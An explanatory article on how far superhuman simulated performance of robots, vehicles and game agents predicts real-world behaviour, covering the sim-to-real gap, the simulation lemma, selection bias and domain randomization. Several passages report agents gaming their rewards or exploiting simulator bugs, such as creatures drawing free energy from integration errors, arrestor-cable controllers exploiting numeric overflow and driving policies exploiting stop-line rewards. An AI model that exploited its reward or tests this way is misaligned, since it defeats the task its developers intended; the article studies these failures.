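# How far superhuman performance in simulation predicts the behaviour of autonomous agents in the real world

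## What a simulated result shows and which claims are built on it

Many robots, vehicles and game-playing programs learn to act inside a simulator, a program that computes how the world, including sensors and other actors, responds to an agent's actions. An agent is any system that takes in observations and chooses its own actions. After training, some agents outperform human experts inside the simulator. In 2020, a program beat an experienced F-16 pilot in the simulated dogfights of the AlphaDogfight Trials. Such a win may be a good reason to let an agent act in a real aircraft or on a real street, depending on what someone wants to conclude from it. People draw at least five different conclusions from the same kind of win.

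### How an agent learns in a simulator

The usual method is reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a numerical reward. It produces a policy, a rule that maps what an agent observes to what it does. In most current systems the policy is a neural network. The simulator supplies an observation, the policy outputs an action, and the simulator computes the next state and a reward. This repeats until the episode ends. A learning algorithm then adjusts the network's parameters, often millions of numbers, so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. Formally, the aim is to find a policy that maximizes the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

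*Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes a recent example, a policy trained to play an online strategy game. Two players move armies over a grid they can only partly see, each trying to capture the other's base to win. The network started with random weights and played both sides. The only rewards were +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. After each batch of games, the algorithm estimated each action's "advantage", meaning how much better or worse it was than the policy's expected play from that position, and made actions with a positive advantage more likely. To limit each update, the formula stops rewarding further increases once an action is more than a small fraction likelier than it was under the policy that played the games. Random play almost never reaches the enemy base, so the researchers first placed the bases 2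 to 6 steps apart and increased the distance in stages to 17–28. Training took seven days on four graphics processors.

This loop only makes the policy better at collecting a specified reward in a programmed environment. Any link to a real task depends on how well that reward and environment represent the task.

### Why people simulate, and what they give up

The most obvious advantage of simulation is speed. With random moves as input, the simulator that Straka and colleagues built computes 42.8 million turns a second on one processor. A turn in the browser game lasts half a second, so each second of computing covers about eight months of play. Learning algorithms need this speed because they require far more practice than people do. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) describes an agent that passed the standard human benchmark on all 57 games in a set of old Atari titles after 390 million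 frames, or about 75 days of play at normal speed. An earlier agent, Agent57, had needed 78 billion frames, or about 41 years. The company Skild AI reports that its robot learned to play real soccer through more than 140 years of simulated self-play, according to Humanoids Daily's *Skild AI’s S1 Learns Soccer Through More Than 140 Years* (2026). Speed figures from different projects are not always comparable. The 42.8 million figure is for the simulator alone, while *Isaac Lab* (2025), which describes a robot simulator, calculates steps per second from the combined time for simulation and learning.

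Cost and safety matter as much for physical machines. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists hardware cost, dependence on people and the difficulty of automation as the bottlenecks in collecting data on real robots. A half-trained policy also makes a robot fall over and hit things, which does no damage in a simulator. Measurement is exact too, because the simulator stores the true position of every object, so nobody needs a camera or a judge to decide whether the cup reached the shelf. An experimenter can also restart exactly the same episode as often as she likes, which she can't do with a real robot.

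People who use a simulator give up some fidelity, which is how closely it reproduces the physics, images, timing or behaviour of the real setting. The amount varies enormously. Straka and colleagues replayed 10,000 ranked human and machine games in their simulator, and the board matched the game's own engine on every cell at every turn. For a game like that, the simulator is the same as the environment the agent will meet, apart from the opponents. Robot simulators are far less faithful, and Aljalbout and colleagues consider perfect fidelity computationally infeasible in realistic robotic settings, partly because of friction, noise and sensor delay.

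Performance therefore tends to change when a policy leaves the simulator. The sim-to-real gap is the difference between a policy's performance in simulation and its performance on the same task in the world. Aljalbout and colleagues write it as |J_sim(π) − J_real(π)|, where π is the policy and J its expected total reward, and call it the "performance gap". They reserve "reality gap" for the difference between the simulated and real environments. The performance gap depends on the policy as well as the simulator, so one simulator can have a small gap for a cautious policy and a large one for a policy that relies on a quirk of the simulated physics. A crude simulator can still produce a policy that works in the world if the policy is robust to the simulator's errors.

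The phrase "reality gap" comes from evolutionary robotics, which in the 1990s bred robot controllers by artificial selection. Rodney Brooks had warned in 1992 of "a real danger (in fact, a near certainty)" that programs which worked on simulated robots would fail completely on real ones. Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey (1995) tested this in *Noise and the reality gap* with the Khepera, a two-wheeled robot less than six centimetres across. They evolved controllers in simulations with no noise, with the noise they had measured on the robot, and with double that noise, then marked out of ten how well the real robot's behaviour matched the simulation. The averages were 6.2, 8 and 6.8 for avoiding obstacles, and 5.6, 7.8 and 5.4 for seeking a light. These are the researchers' own subjective marks for five controllers per setting, so the ordering is suggestive at most. One failure is more informative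 than the averages. A controller evolved without noise scored well in simulation by circling its arena with turns of exactly ninety degrees, but the real robot never turns exactly ninety degrees, and it ended up hitting things. Jakobi and colleagues also discussed adding extra noise to mask a simulator's errors, an idea that domain randomization later took much further.

### What "superhuman" refers to

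"Superhuman" here means better than named human experts on a stated measure under stated rules. A superhuman system can still fail, or be worse than people at other tasks. Chess programs are a clear case of superhuman performance. *Superhuman Isn't Well Specified*, a post on the forum LessWrong, puts the best programs at a rating of about 3700 and the top human player at 2837. Under the rating formula, a player that far behind would be expected to score less than one point in a hundred games. The post contrasts this with CheXNet, a 2017 program for detecting pneumonia on X-rays, which did better than three of the four radiologists in its study, so it is unclear whether to call it superhuman.

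The Generals.io agent beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18, and it came first in all ten weekly standings during two months on the public ladder. These results make it superhuman at the two-player game, but not unbeatable, since it lost about a quarter of its games against the first player and over a third against the second.

The meaning of a win over humans depends on which humans played and under what conditions. Ace is a table tennis robot that learned its policy for rallies through reinforcement learning in simulation. Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026) reports that in early 2026 Ace beat Miu Hirano, once ranked fifth among the world's women, but failed to win a match against Ono, whose best ranking among men was 296th. Hirano guessed that the robot might make the top ten among women and would be around 50th among men. All the opponents were playing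 it for the first time, and five of the nine sessions had no outside umpires. Ace also sees the game differently from a human player, through nine cameras placed around the court, according to Fortune's *Meet Ace, the paddle-wielding robot who just beat humans at ping pong* (2026). Sony AI's *Inside Project Ace* gives its delay from seeing to acting as 20.2 milliseconds, against roughly 230 for elite players. The wins are real, but they are partly due to the cameras and motors, and a buyer who could not install nine cameras would not be getting the system that played these matches.

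The choice of score can matter just as much. Atari researchers usually normalize an agent's score in each game as (agent − random play) / (human − random play), where the human is an average player, so 100% means equal to that player. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (Fan, 2021) used the human world record instead and found that agents had yet to beat at least 35 of the 57 records, at a time when researchers were already calling agents superhuman across the whole set. Agent57's mean on this stricter scale was still about 126%, because very high scores in a few games can pull up a mean. These results are old and today's agents are stronger, but a high mean can still hide weak results in individual games. Human baselines are also a problem outside games. *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency* (Wei, Paskov and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 115 human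 baselines for general-purpose AI models and concluded that existing methods were neither rigorous nor well documented enough to measure differences between people and models reliably.

### Five claims that people rest on a simulated win

The least demanding claim is that the task can be done. For example, a household robot loads a dishwasher in simulation, and its maker concludes that a machine with those arms and cameras can load a real one. One real success would prove this, provided that somebody also reports the conditions and the number of attempts. The simulated success shows that a solution exists under the simulator's physics, but that solution may rely on plates and hinges behaving in ways that real ones do not. Sony's engineers treat a serve that looks competitive in simulation as a candidate for Ace, try it on the real table, and drop it if it fails.

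The next claim is that policy A is better than policy B. Suppose a hospital has two versions of the software for its delivery cart and picks the one that gets stuck less often in simulated corridors. The simulator can be far off on both success rates and still rank the versions correctly. If A falls from 95% in simulation to 70% in the real building, and B from 90% to 60%, A is still the better choice. The hospital needs evidence that the simulator's errors do not change the ranking. This requires paired trials, in which the same policy does the same task from the same starting conditions once in simulation and once in reality. The trials must cover a fair number of policies, including some that perform as similarly as A and B. A claim that a program beats a human expert is also a comparison of this kind, with the expert in place of B, but it is harder to support because moving from simulation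 to reality may help or hurt the person and the program by different amounts.

A correct ranking is of little use to a strawberry grower who has read that a robot picks 90% of ripe berries in simulation and wants to know how many it will pick in her field. She needs to know whether the real rate will be about as high. Supporting that claim requires measuring the gap between the simulated and real rates, with conditions such as wet leaves occurring as often as they do in the field, and with enough real attempts to estimate the real rate precisely. Even 90 successes in 100 independent real attempts give a 95% confidence interval of about 83% to 94% for the true rate.

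A claim about how rarely a driverless taxi will crash needs a great deal of evidence. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) cites a human rate of one police-reported crash per 800,000 kilometres in the United States, and one crash per 24,800 kilometres in San Francisco. If crashes occur independently at a constant rate, a car that matches the US human average has a chance of e⁻³, about 5%, of driving 2.4 million kilometres without a crash. A taxi must therefore drive roughly that far without a crash to show with 95% confidence that it crashes less often than the human average. Against the San Francisco rate, the distance is about 74,000 kilometres, so the meaning of "safer than a human driver" depends heavily on which human rate is used. A simulator can cover either distance quickly, but the result supports a claim about real streets only if there is evidence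 that dangerous situations arise about as often in the simulation, and that the simulated car fails in them when the real one would.

The hardest claim to support is that a dangerous behaviour will not occur, for example that a robot lawnmower will never run its blade over a child's foot. No number of clean runs proves such a claim, because a single later failure would refute it. High average skill is also weak evidence for it. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent specifically to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. It won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although it played Go badly enough to lose to amateurs. It had learned to lure KataGo into losing a large ring-shaped group of stones, a trick that human experts could then copy without a computer's help. The weakness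 was in KataGo's policy, in positions that ordinary play seldom reaches. A sim-to-real gap could not have caused it, because Go is the same game on a computer as on a board.

*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) reports on driving policies trained in simulation on a map of Tartu, Estonia, with the aim of driving there. In scenarios the researchers constructed, the policies almost always turned from the correct lane and got through intersections without collisions. But they also ignored stop signs, exploited the reward at traffic-light stop lines and relied too heavily on other vehicles to cooperate. A test that counted only collisions among cooperative cars could miss all three faults.

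Evidence for a claim of this last kind would have to include a determined search for the failure by someone who is free to choose the conditions and has an incentive to find it. It would also have to include something that does not depend on sampling. This could be a proof that covers every condition in a stated model, together with grounds for thinking that the world stays inside the model. It could also be a safeguard outside the policy that engineers can test on its own, such as a brake that stops the mower's blade when anything touches the housing.

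## Why performance changes outside the simulator

A policy's score changes in the real world when the simulator is wrong about something the policy relies on. The simulator can misrepresent the physics, the timing, what the policy observes, or how people and other machines behave. Training tends to make the problem worse because it favours policies that score well partly because of these errors.

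### Contact, friction and air

Contact is hard to simulate because forces change quickly over very small distances. When a cup meets a table, the force between them jumps from zero to the weight of the cup almost at once. Most simulators replace this with a simple rule, such as a stiff spring between two rigid bodies. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (He and Xu, 2026) points out that real contact also depends on the fine texture of the surfaces, which standard robot description files do not record.

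*Validating Robotics Simulators on Real-World Impacts* (Acosta, Yang and Posa, 2021) compared three popular simulators on about the simplest contact problem there is. The researchers used recordings of 550 tosses of a 10-centimetre acrylic cube onto a wooden table. For each toss, they started a simulated cube from the same state as the real one, and they tuned each simulator's friction, stiffness and damping to fit the recordings as closely as possible. The average position error was still 13.5% of the cube's width in Drake, 14.9% in Bullet and 25.1% in MuJoCo. The average rotation error was between 16 and 22 degrees, with a standard deviation of about 20 degrees, so some tosses were far worse than the average. The researchers thought the simulators did surprisingly well, and an error of a centimetre or two is harmless for many tasks, though far too large for putting a key in a lock.

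Tilting the table gave a friction coefficient of 0.18, but the best-fitting values were 0.10 in Drake, 0.22 in MuJoCo and 0.36 in Bullet. The fitted values probably compensated for errors elsewhere in the contact model, so a value that works for tossed cubes may be wrong for a gripper that has to hold one.

Airflow around drones is similarly hard to simulate. A simple drag formula may be good enough for slow flight, but at high speed the air around the propellers becomes much harder to model. Aljalbout and colleagues describe a project that trained a neural network to supply the forces and torques that a standard propeller model missed. Turbulence is harder still because it is chaotic, so tiny differences at the start grow into completely different gusts. A simulator can at best produce realistic gusts, not the exact ones a particular drone will meet.

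### Delay and the limits of motors

Many simulators pause while the policy computes its next action. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) explains that the action therefore seems to take effect at once, whereas a real robot keeps moving during the computation and then receives a command based on an old measurement. A policy that runs 10 to 50 times a second has 20 to 100 milliseconds between updates. *Physical AI* (2026) notes that in humanoid robots, delays from sensing, state estimation, the policy's computation, communication and the motors add up.

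Many simulators let a motor produce any torque immediately. According to *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* (2025), a real motor responds gradually, which smooths out rapid commands, and its voltage, current and temperature all limit what it can deliver. The battery's voltage also drops under heavy load, so the robot can be short of torque just when the policy commands its fastest movement.

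A spinning motor generates a voltage that opposes the battery's, so the faster it turns, the less torque it can produce. In *Extending the Speed Limit of Quadrupedal Locomotion*, Tao, Cheng and colleagues (2026) modelled this limit in detail when training a policy for BlackPanther2, a four-legged robot. They trained another policy with a cruder limit that allowed too much torque at high speed, then tested both in a second simulator with realistic constraints. The policy trained with the detailed limit reached 12.4 metres a second. The other reached 11.0 and pitched and rolled about 21% more by the researchers' measure, because it had learned to run with torque that the motors could not supply.

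Outdoors, BlackPanther2 reached 11.65 metres a second, 6% below its simulated top speed. Tao and colleagues list three earlier projects that reported both simulated and real top speeds. Hound, whose developers also modelled the motor's operating limits, fell from 6.5 to 5.9 metres a second, a loss of 9%. The other two robots fell from 5.7 to 3.9 and from 6.7 to 4.1, losses of 32% and 39%. These are different robots on different ground, so the motor model may not explain all of the difference. But the pattern fits a 2018 project that He and Xu describe, in which a quadruped's policy transferred only after the researchers improved the motor model. Real performance can also exceed simulated performance, as when BlackPanther2 reached 13.2 metres a second on a treadmill.

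### Noisy sensors and state estimation

Outside the simulator, a robot has to work out positions and speeds from imperfect sensor readings (state estimation). Researchers often prepare a policy for this by adding random noise to the simulated readings, but this noise is usually simpler than real sensor noise. According to Aljalbout and colleagues, many simulators draw it from a bell curve of fixed width, while real sensor noise depends on surfaces, lighting and motion, and is correlated from one moment to the next.

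The correlation matters because a policy can average out independent errors but not shared ones. Suppose a depth camera measures the distance to a mug, and each reading has an independent error of about 5 millimetres. The average of 25 readings will be off by about 1 millimetre. But if the mug's shiny glaze shifts every reading by 5 millimetres in the same direction, the average will be off by 5 millimetres however many readings the robot takes, and the gripper may miss the mug.

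Filtering out noise also causes delay. BlackPanther2 estimates its own speed from its joints and motion sensors, and vibration disturbs the estimate during a sprint, so Tao and colleagues smoothed it with a 3-hertz filter. The simplest such filter lags by about 53 milliseconds. With that lag, a robot accelerating at 4 metres per second squared would underestimate its speed by about 0.2 metres a second. That error is small for a robot running in a straight line, but a similar lag could matter for one about to jump.

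### Information that no sensor could supply

A policy can also learn from information it will not have in the real world. Many driving simulators give the policy the exact positions and speeds of nearby road users, including those hidden behind a building. The simulated dogfights mentioned earlier also provided perfect state information.

*Pictura* (Yin, Ramzi et al., 2026) compared a driving policy of this kind, which had full information, with one that saw only simple drawings of what its cameras would show. The researchers removed one road user at a time from the policies' observations, about 88,000 times, and measured how the probability of braking changed. Removing a completely hidden road user made no difference to the camera policy but still changed what the full-information policy did. At blind corners, the camera policy slowed down whether or not a car was coming, while the full-information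 policy sped up when the road behind the corner was empty, which no real driver could have known.

On the maps used for training, the policy with full information drove 33.5 kilometres per infraction in medium traffic, against 11.6 for the camera policy. The camera policy's lower score came mostly from running red lights that were only a few pixels wide in its images. Anyone choosing between the two by that score would have picked the policy that relies on information about objects hidden behind walls. All of these tests took place in simulation, so they do not establish how either policy would drive a real car.

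The problem can persist even when the final policy uses only real sensors, because it may have learned from a teacher with more information. In CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, researchers commonly train a student to copy an expert program from camera and laser data. The expert has full information, so the student sees it brake for no visible reason. *LEAD* (Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues, 2025) restricted the expert to road users that the student's cameras could show and made it drive more cautiously in the dark and in heavy rain, while keeping the student's design and the amount of data the same. The student's driving score, which combines the share of the route completed with penalties for infractions, rose from 22.5 to 34.1 out of 100 on routes of about 2 kilometres, but only from 83.6 to 84.9 on routes of about 150 metres. The expert's own score did not change. Since the physics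 was the same throughout, differences in information were enough to cause a large loss on the long routes.

### People and opponents

Simulated people are usually much simpler than real ones. Aljalbout and colleagues write that the simulated ones tend to follow preset movements with a few basic reactions, and that a policy may exploit this. If the people in a simulated hospital always step aside for a delivery cart, the cart learns that it never has to slow down. In a real hospital, it could then hit a visitor who is looking at a phone and doesn't step aside.

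Self-play has a similar problem. In the simulator that Yin and colleagues built, a single policy controls all the moving cars, cyclists and pedestrians, so each of them learns in traffic where everyone else reacts much as it would. Such training can easily produce policies that rely too heavily on other vehicles to cooperate, as the Tartu driving policies did. Real people's behaviour also depends partly on the policy itself, so an engineer cannot measure it once and expect it to stay roughly the same, as with the friction of a floor. Drivers who discover that a driverless taxi always gives way may start cutting in front of it, and data recorded before the taxi arrived would not show this.

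### How small errors add up: the simulation lemma

An error at one step changes what the policy observes at the next, so errors can build up. The simulation lemma, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced in 2002, bounds the total effect for a fixed policy that runs both in the real world and in a simulator. Let V_real(s) be the policy's expected total reward in the world from state s, and V_sim(s) the same quantity in the simulator, with later rewards discounted by a factor g at each step (the γ of the previous section). Each reward lies between 0 and 1, so both values lie between 0 and 1 + g + g² + … = 1/(1 − g).

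The simulator and the real world have the same rewards and differ only in the probabilities of the next state. Let e be the largest total-variation error at any step, meaning the largest difference between an event's probability in the simulator and its probability in the real world. For example, if a robot slips on 3% of its steps in reality and 2% in simulation, and everything else matches, then e is 0.01.

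The value of a state is its immediate reward plus the discounted average value of the next state, s′:

V_real(s) = r(s) + g · E_real[V_real(s′)]

V_sim(s) = r(s) + g · E_sim[V_sim(s′)]

Here E_real and E_sim are averages over the real and simulated next states. Subtracting the second line from the first removes r(s). Adding and subtracting g · E_sim[V_real(s′)] then splits the difference into two parts:

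V_real(s) − V_sim(s) = g · (E_real[V_real(s′)] − E_sim[V_real(s′)]) + g · E_sim[V_real(s′) − V_sim(s′)]

The first part compares two averages of the same values. The two sets of probabilities differ by moving at most e of probability from some states to others, and each move can change the value by at most 1/(1 − g). This part is therefore at most g · e/(1 − g). The second part is the average difference that remains from the next state onward. If D is the largest difference from any starting state, this part is at most g · D. Together they give

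D ≤ g · e/(1 − g) + g · D, and therefore D ≤ g · e/(1 − g)².

One factor of 1/(1 − g) reflects how much a single error can change the value, and the other reflects the number of steps at which an error can happen. With g = 0.99, values run from 0 to 100. An error of e = 0.001 per step then allows a difference of 9.9 points, while e = 0.01 allows 99 points, almost the full range, which makes the bound useless.

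Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, found that this argument counts some errors twice, because it adds a fresh error at every step even for runs that have already gone wrong. Without the double counting, the limit is 1/(1 − g) − 1/(1 − g(1 − e)), or about 9.0 points for e = 0.001 and 49.7 for e = 0.01. They constructed a case that reaches this limit, so no smaller limit can hold in every case. It corresponds to a robot that never falls in simulation but in reality has a probability e of falling at each step, and never gets up once it has fallen. With e = 0.001 and 50 steps a second, such a robot has about a 5% chance of staying upright for a minute.

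Most simulator errors do less damage than the bound allows. The bound uses the worst error in any state, including states the policy never visits. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) gives a version of the lemma that instead uses the average error over the states the policy visits in the simulator. The bound also assumes that every error does as much harm as possible and that all errors push the score in the same direction. In practice, a foot that lands slightly to the left usually does no harm, and the next may land slightly to the right. Total variation is also a crude measure of physical error. If the simulator predicts that a foot will land at exactly one point and the real foot always lands a micrometre away, the total-variation error is 1, the largest possible, although the difference has no practical importance. The lemma explains why errors may matter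 more in long tasks, but it isn't a reliable way to predict the gap for a particular robot.

### Why strong optimization makes matters worse

The lemma takes the policy as given. In practice, a training algorithm chooses the policy because it scores well in the simulator, and a high score can come from real skill or from simulator errors in the policy's favour. Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, call the resulting overestimate the "simulation optimization bias". They define it as

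E[max Ĵ(θ)] − max E[J(θ)] ≥ 0,

where θ stands for the policy's parameters, Ĵ is its score in a random sample of simulators, and E[J] is its average score over all the simulators that might have been drawn. The bias is never negative, even if the simulators are right on average.

Suppose two policies would both score 50 in reality, and the simulator's error for each is independently +10 or −10 points with equal probability. Each simulated score is right on average. But the higher of the two is 60 three times out of four and 40 otherwise, so it averages 55, which is 5 points above what either policy would score in reality.

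The bias grows with the number of candidates. Suppose a team trains 100 policies whose true scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 5 points, and the simulator adds an independent normal error with the same standard deviation. The simulated scores then have a standard deviation of √(25 + 25), about 7.1. The best of 100 draws from a normal distribution lies on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner leads the average policy by about 17.7 points in simulation. Skill and error contribute equally to the spread, so on average only half of that lead, about 8.9 points, is real. With 10,000 policies, the simulated lead would be about 27.2 points and the real one about 13.6, so the winner would be a better policy, but its simulated score would be further above its true score.

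Reinforcement learning can favour simulator errors in the same way, even though it doesn't pick from a fixed list, because each update moves the policy towards whatever scored well. Muratore and colleagues trained policies for two laboratory machines, one that balances a ball on a tilting plate and one that balances a pole on a moving cart. Policies trained in a single simulator with the manufacturer's parameters solved both tasks in simulation. On the real machines, they failed in all but two of the ball trials (40 per policy) and in every pole trial (10 per policy). The experiment does not separate selection bias from ordinary errors in the simulator's physics.

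Normally distributed errors are a mild case because very large ones almost never occur, but a bug in the simulator can add an enormous amount to the score of the few policies that trigger it. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman et al., 2018) collects examples from researchers who evolve programs and virtual creatures. In one example from the 1990s, Karl Sims evolved creatures to swim in simulated water. His simulator calculated movement in small time steps, using a method that was accurate enough for ordinary motion but built up errors when something moved very fast. Some creatures evolved to twitch small body parts rapidly, and the resulting errors gave them free energy that drove them through the water at impossible speeds.

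In 1997, Feldt tried to evolve software to control the cable that stops aircraft landing on a carrier, with as little force on the plane and pilot as possible. Almost immediately, the search produced programs with nearly perfect scores. They braked so hard that the force exceeded the largest number the computer could store and rolled over to zero, so the simulator scored violent landings as gentle ones. The navigation agents that slid along simulated walls, discussed two sections later, also relied on a physics error. Feldt's example comes from a collection by Lehman and colleagues, who chose stories because they were surprising, so the collection can't be used to estimate how common such bugs are.

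If a simulator has bugs, searching through more policies can produce a worse one. In the example above, if one policy in a thousand triggers a bug that adds 50 points to its simulated score, and is otherwise no better than average, a search of 100 policies will probably include no such policy. The winner's real lead is still about 8 points on average. A search of 10,000 will include about ten, which will take all the top places. The winner's real lead then drops to about 5 points, although its simulated lead is around 60.

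### Why many policies work anyway

Selection bias reduces a simulated lead but doesn't necessarily remove it. In the example with 100 policies and normal errors, choosing the best policy by true score would gain 12.5 points. Choosing by simulator score would gain 8.9 points, still much better than picking at random. If the simulator's errors had a standard deviation of 2 points instead of 5, the real lead would be about 11.6 points. A second simulator can catch many of the bugs, because a trick that depends on how one program calculates contact is unlikely to work in another. Tao and colleagues trained in one simulator and tested in another before putting the robot on the ground. This check would miss errors that both simulators share, such as a wrong value for the robot's mass.

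Feedback is another reason. The cube that Acosta and colleagues studied could not correct its path once it was in the air, whereas a robot can detect drift and steer back. Suppose an unmodelled slope pushes a robot 1 millimetre sideways at every step. If it never corrects, it will be a metre off after 1,000 steps. If at each step it also moves back by a fifth of its current distance from the line, it will settle 5 millimetres away, because there the correction exactly cancels the push. This correction works without a model of the slope in either the policy or the simulator.

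Feedback only works if the robot can measure the error, has the strength to correct it and acts soon enough. If the robot's position reading is eight steps old (160 milliseconds at 50 steps a second), the same rule keeps correcting for drift it has already undone, and the robot swings further from the line each time. This problem would not appear in a simulator where measurements arrive instantly.

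## Training a policy so that it works outside the simulator

An engineer who knows that a robot's position readings are eight steps old can add the same delay to the simulator. Usually, though, nobody knows the exact delay, the friction of the floor, or the robot's mass once it is carrying something. Domain randomization avoids the need to know these values by training the policy in many simulators with randomly drawn parameters, so that the real values may fall within the range it was trained on.

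### How domain randomization works

The engineer lists the parameters that are uncertain and likely to matter, then chooses a range for each. At the start of every episode, the training program draws a value for each parameter and runs the policy in a simulator with those values, usually without giving them to the policy. The learning algorithm updates the policy as usual.

Let μ stand for one draw of all the parameters, ρ for the distribution they come from, and J(π, μ) for the expected total reward of policy π in a simulator with those values. Training looks for the policy π that maximizes the average score over the draws:

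E[J(π, μ)], with μ drawn from ρ.

Varying the simulator's parameters between episodes makes some of its errors harder to exploit. A trick that works only at one exact value of friction earns little reward when friction changes every episode. But a bug that is present at every setting is as easy to exploit as before.

Choosing the range involves a trade-off. For example, suppose a drone flies towards a wall and starts braking 10 metres away with a constant force of 5 newtons. Its score is its approach speed in metres per second if it stops in time, and zero if it hits the wall. Braking can remove 5 × 10 = 50 joules of energy, so a drone of mass m kilograms stops in time if its kinetic energy, ½mv², is at most 50 joules, which means its speed v is at most 10/√m. The policy has no access to the drone's mass, so it must use the same approach speed for all masses.

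If the simulated drone always weighs exactly 1 kg, the best speed is 10 metres a second, but at that speed any extra weight makes the drone hit the wall. If the mass varies evenly between 0.9 and 1.1 kg, the best speed is 9.5, which still lets the heaviest drone stop in time. With a range of 0.5 to 2 kg, it is 7.1. If an added camera brings the real drone to 1.3 kg, the policy trained on the narrow range crashes, while the one trained on the wide range stops after 6.5 metres. If the real drone weighs 1 kg, the wide-range policy flies about a quarter slower than the narrow-range policy, which would also have stopped in time.

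An engineer can also optimize the worst case instead of the average, by looking for the policy that maximizes

min J(π, μ), with μ anywhere in the range.

Both objectives lead to the same speeds in the example so far, but they can differ when the bad case is rare. Suppose the drone weighs 1 kg in 95% of draws, and 4 kg in the other 5% because it is carrying a parcel. At 10 metres a second, it crashes whenever it carries a parcel but still scores 9.5 on average. At 5 metres a second, it never crashes but scores only 5. The faster speed is therefore best under the average objective, and the slower one under the worst-case objective. The slower speed would also be best under the average objective if each crash subtracted more than 90 points, so the penalty for a crash can matter as much as the choice of objective.

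The weakness of worst-case training is that the most extreme value in the range determines the result, however implausible it is. A careless upper limit of 25 kg would slow the drone to 2 metres a second. Aljalbout and colleagues describe a related method, adversarial training, in which a second agent learns to apply the disturbances that most disrupt the first.

### Early results with images and pushing

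In 1995, Jakobi and colleagues discussed masking a simulator's errors with extra noise. Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) tried a far more extreme version of this on images in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*. They trained a neural network to locate an object on a table from a single camera picture, using only simulated pictures that looked nothing like a laboratory. The table, floor, robot and objects had random colours, gradients or checker patterns. The lights and camera position also varied, and up to ten irrelevant objects lay on the table.

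The average error on 480 real webcam pictures was about 1.5 centimetres, at least three times the 0.3 to 0.5 centimetres in simulation, but still small enough for grasping. A robot using two of the most accurate networks picked up the right object in 38 of 40 cluttered scenes.

Some kinds of variation mattered much more than others. Accuracy fell sharply when training used fewer than 1,000 textures. Networks trained without irrelevant objects in the scene were off by 7.2 centimetres when real ones were present, compared with 1.8 centimetres for the full method. Adding random noise to the pictures made almost no difference.

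In *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017) randomized the physics of a simulator in which a robot arm had to push a puck to a target on a table. They varied 95 parameters over very wide ranges. For example, each part of the arm could have from a quarter to four times its normal mass, and the puck's friction coefficient ran from 0.1 to 5. The researchers did little to match the simulator to the real arm, and the simulated and real arms moved visibly differently when given the same commands.

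The policy succeeded in 91% of simulated trials and in 25 of 28 real ones (89%). A policy trained without randomization failed in all 10 of its real trials. The task allowed a fairly large error, since the puck only had to end up within 7 centimetres of the target, slightly more than its own radius. With only 28 real trials, the result is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 73% to 96%, but the difference between the two policies is too large to be luck.

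Peng and colleagues also trained policies with one kind of randomization switched off. The real-world success rate fell to 29% with a fixed time between actions and to 25% without sensor noise. It fell less with a fixed puck friction (48%) or fixed masses for the arm (64%). Each figure comes from only 12 to 27 trials, so the exact order is uncertain, but timing and noise seem to have mattered at least as much as friction and mass, which are more obvious things to randomize.

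### The robot hand and automatic domain randomization

*Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (2018) describes a much harder test, for which OpenAI trained a policy in simulation to turn a block between the fingers of a humanoid robot hand. The hand has 24 degrees of freedom, and the policy sends it about 12 commands a second. Whenever the block comes close enough to the target orientation, the policy receives a new target, until the hand drops the block. The score is the number of targets reached in a row.

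OpenAI's team had chosen the randomization ranges by hand, which took months of switching between the simulator and the robot. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) replaced this with automatic domain randomization. Training starts with the simulator's parameters fixed at values measured on the robot. From time to time, the program sets one parameter to the edge of its current range, draws the others at random, and records how well the policy does. Once it has enough results for that edge, it averages them. It then moves the edge outwards by one step if the average is above an upper threshold, or inwards if it is below a lower one.

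The parameter ranges widen only as fast as the policy can handle. The engineer still has to choose which parameters to vary. The method also uses no real-world information beyond its starting values, so the ranges stop widening when the policy's performance drops, and they may end up much narrower or much wider than the variation in the real world.

Akkaya and colleagues tested each policy on the block in 500 simulated trials and 10 real ones. A trial ended after 50 successes, or earlier if the hand dropped the block or ran out of time.

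| Policy | Mean successes in simulation | Mean successes on the real hand |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 policy, original result | 43.4 | 18.8 |
| 2018 policy, run again in 2019 | 33.8 | 4.0 |
| New policy, ranges chosen by hand | 42.5 | 2.7 |
| New policy, automatic ranges, same training time | 40.5 | 13.3 |
| New policy, automatic ranges, longest training | 46.7 | 32.0 |

The hand often failed in real trials. With the manually chosen ranges, the median trial ended after one success. Even the best policy had a median of 42, so at least half of its ten trials ended in a drop or a timeout before reaching 50 successes.

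The fairest comparison is between the two policies with equal training time. The one trained with manually chosen ranges did slightly better in simulation but about five times worse on the real hand, so anyone choosing by simulated score would have picked the wrong policy. The simulated test also favoured that policy because it used the same ranges as its training. The best policy trained for longer and on more computers, so its lead may not be due to wider ranges alone.

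The 2018 policy's score fell from 18.8 to 4.0 when it was retested, although the policy had not changed. The researchers presume that changes to the hand and the simulation since the original tests caused the drop. A real-world score applies to a particular machine in a particular condition, so a repair or a new set of fingertips can make it out of date.

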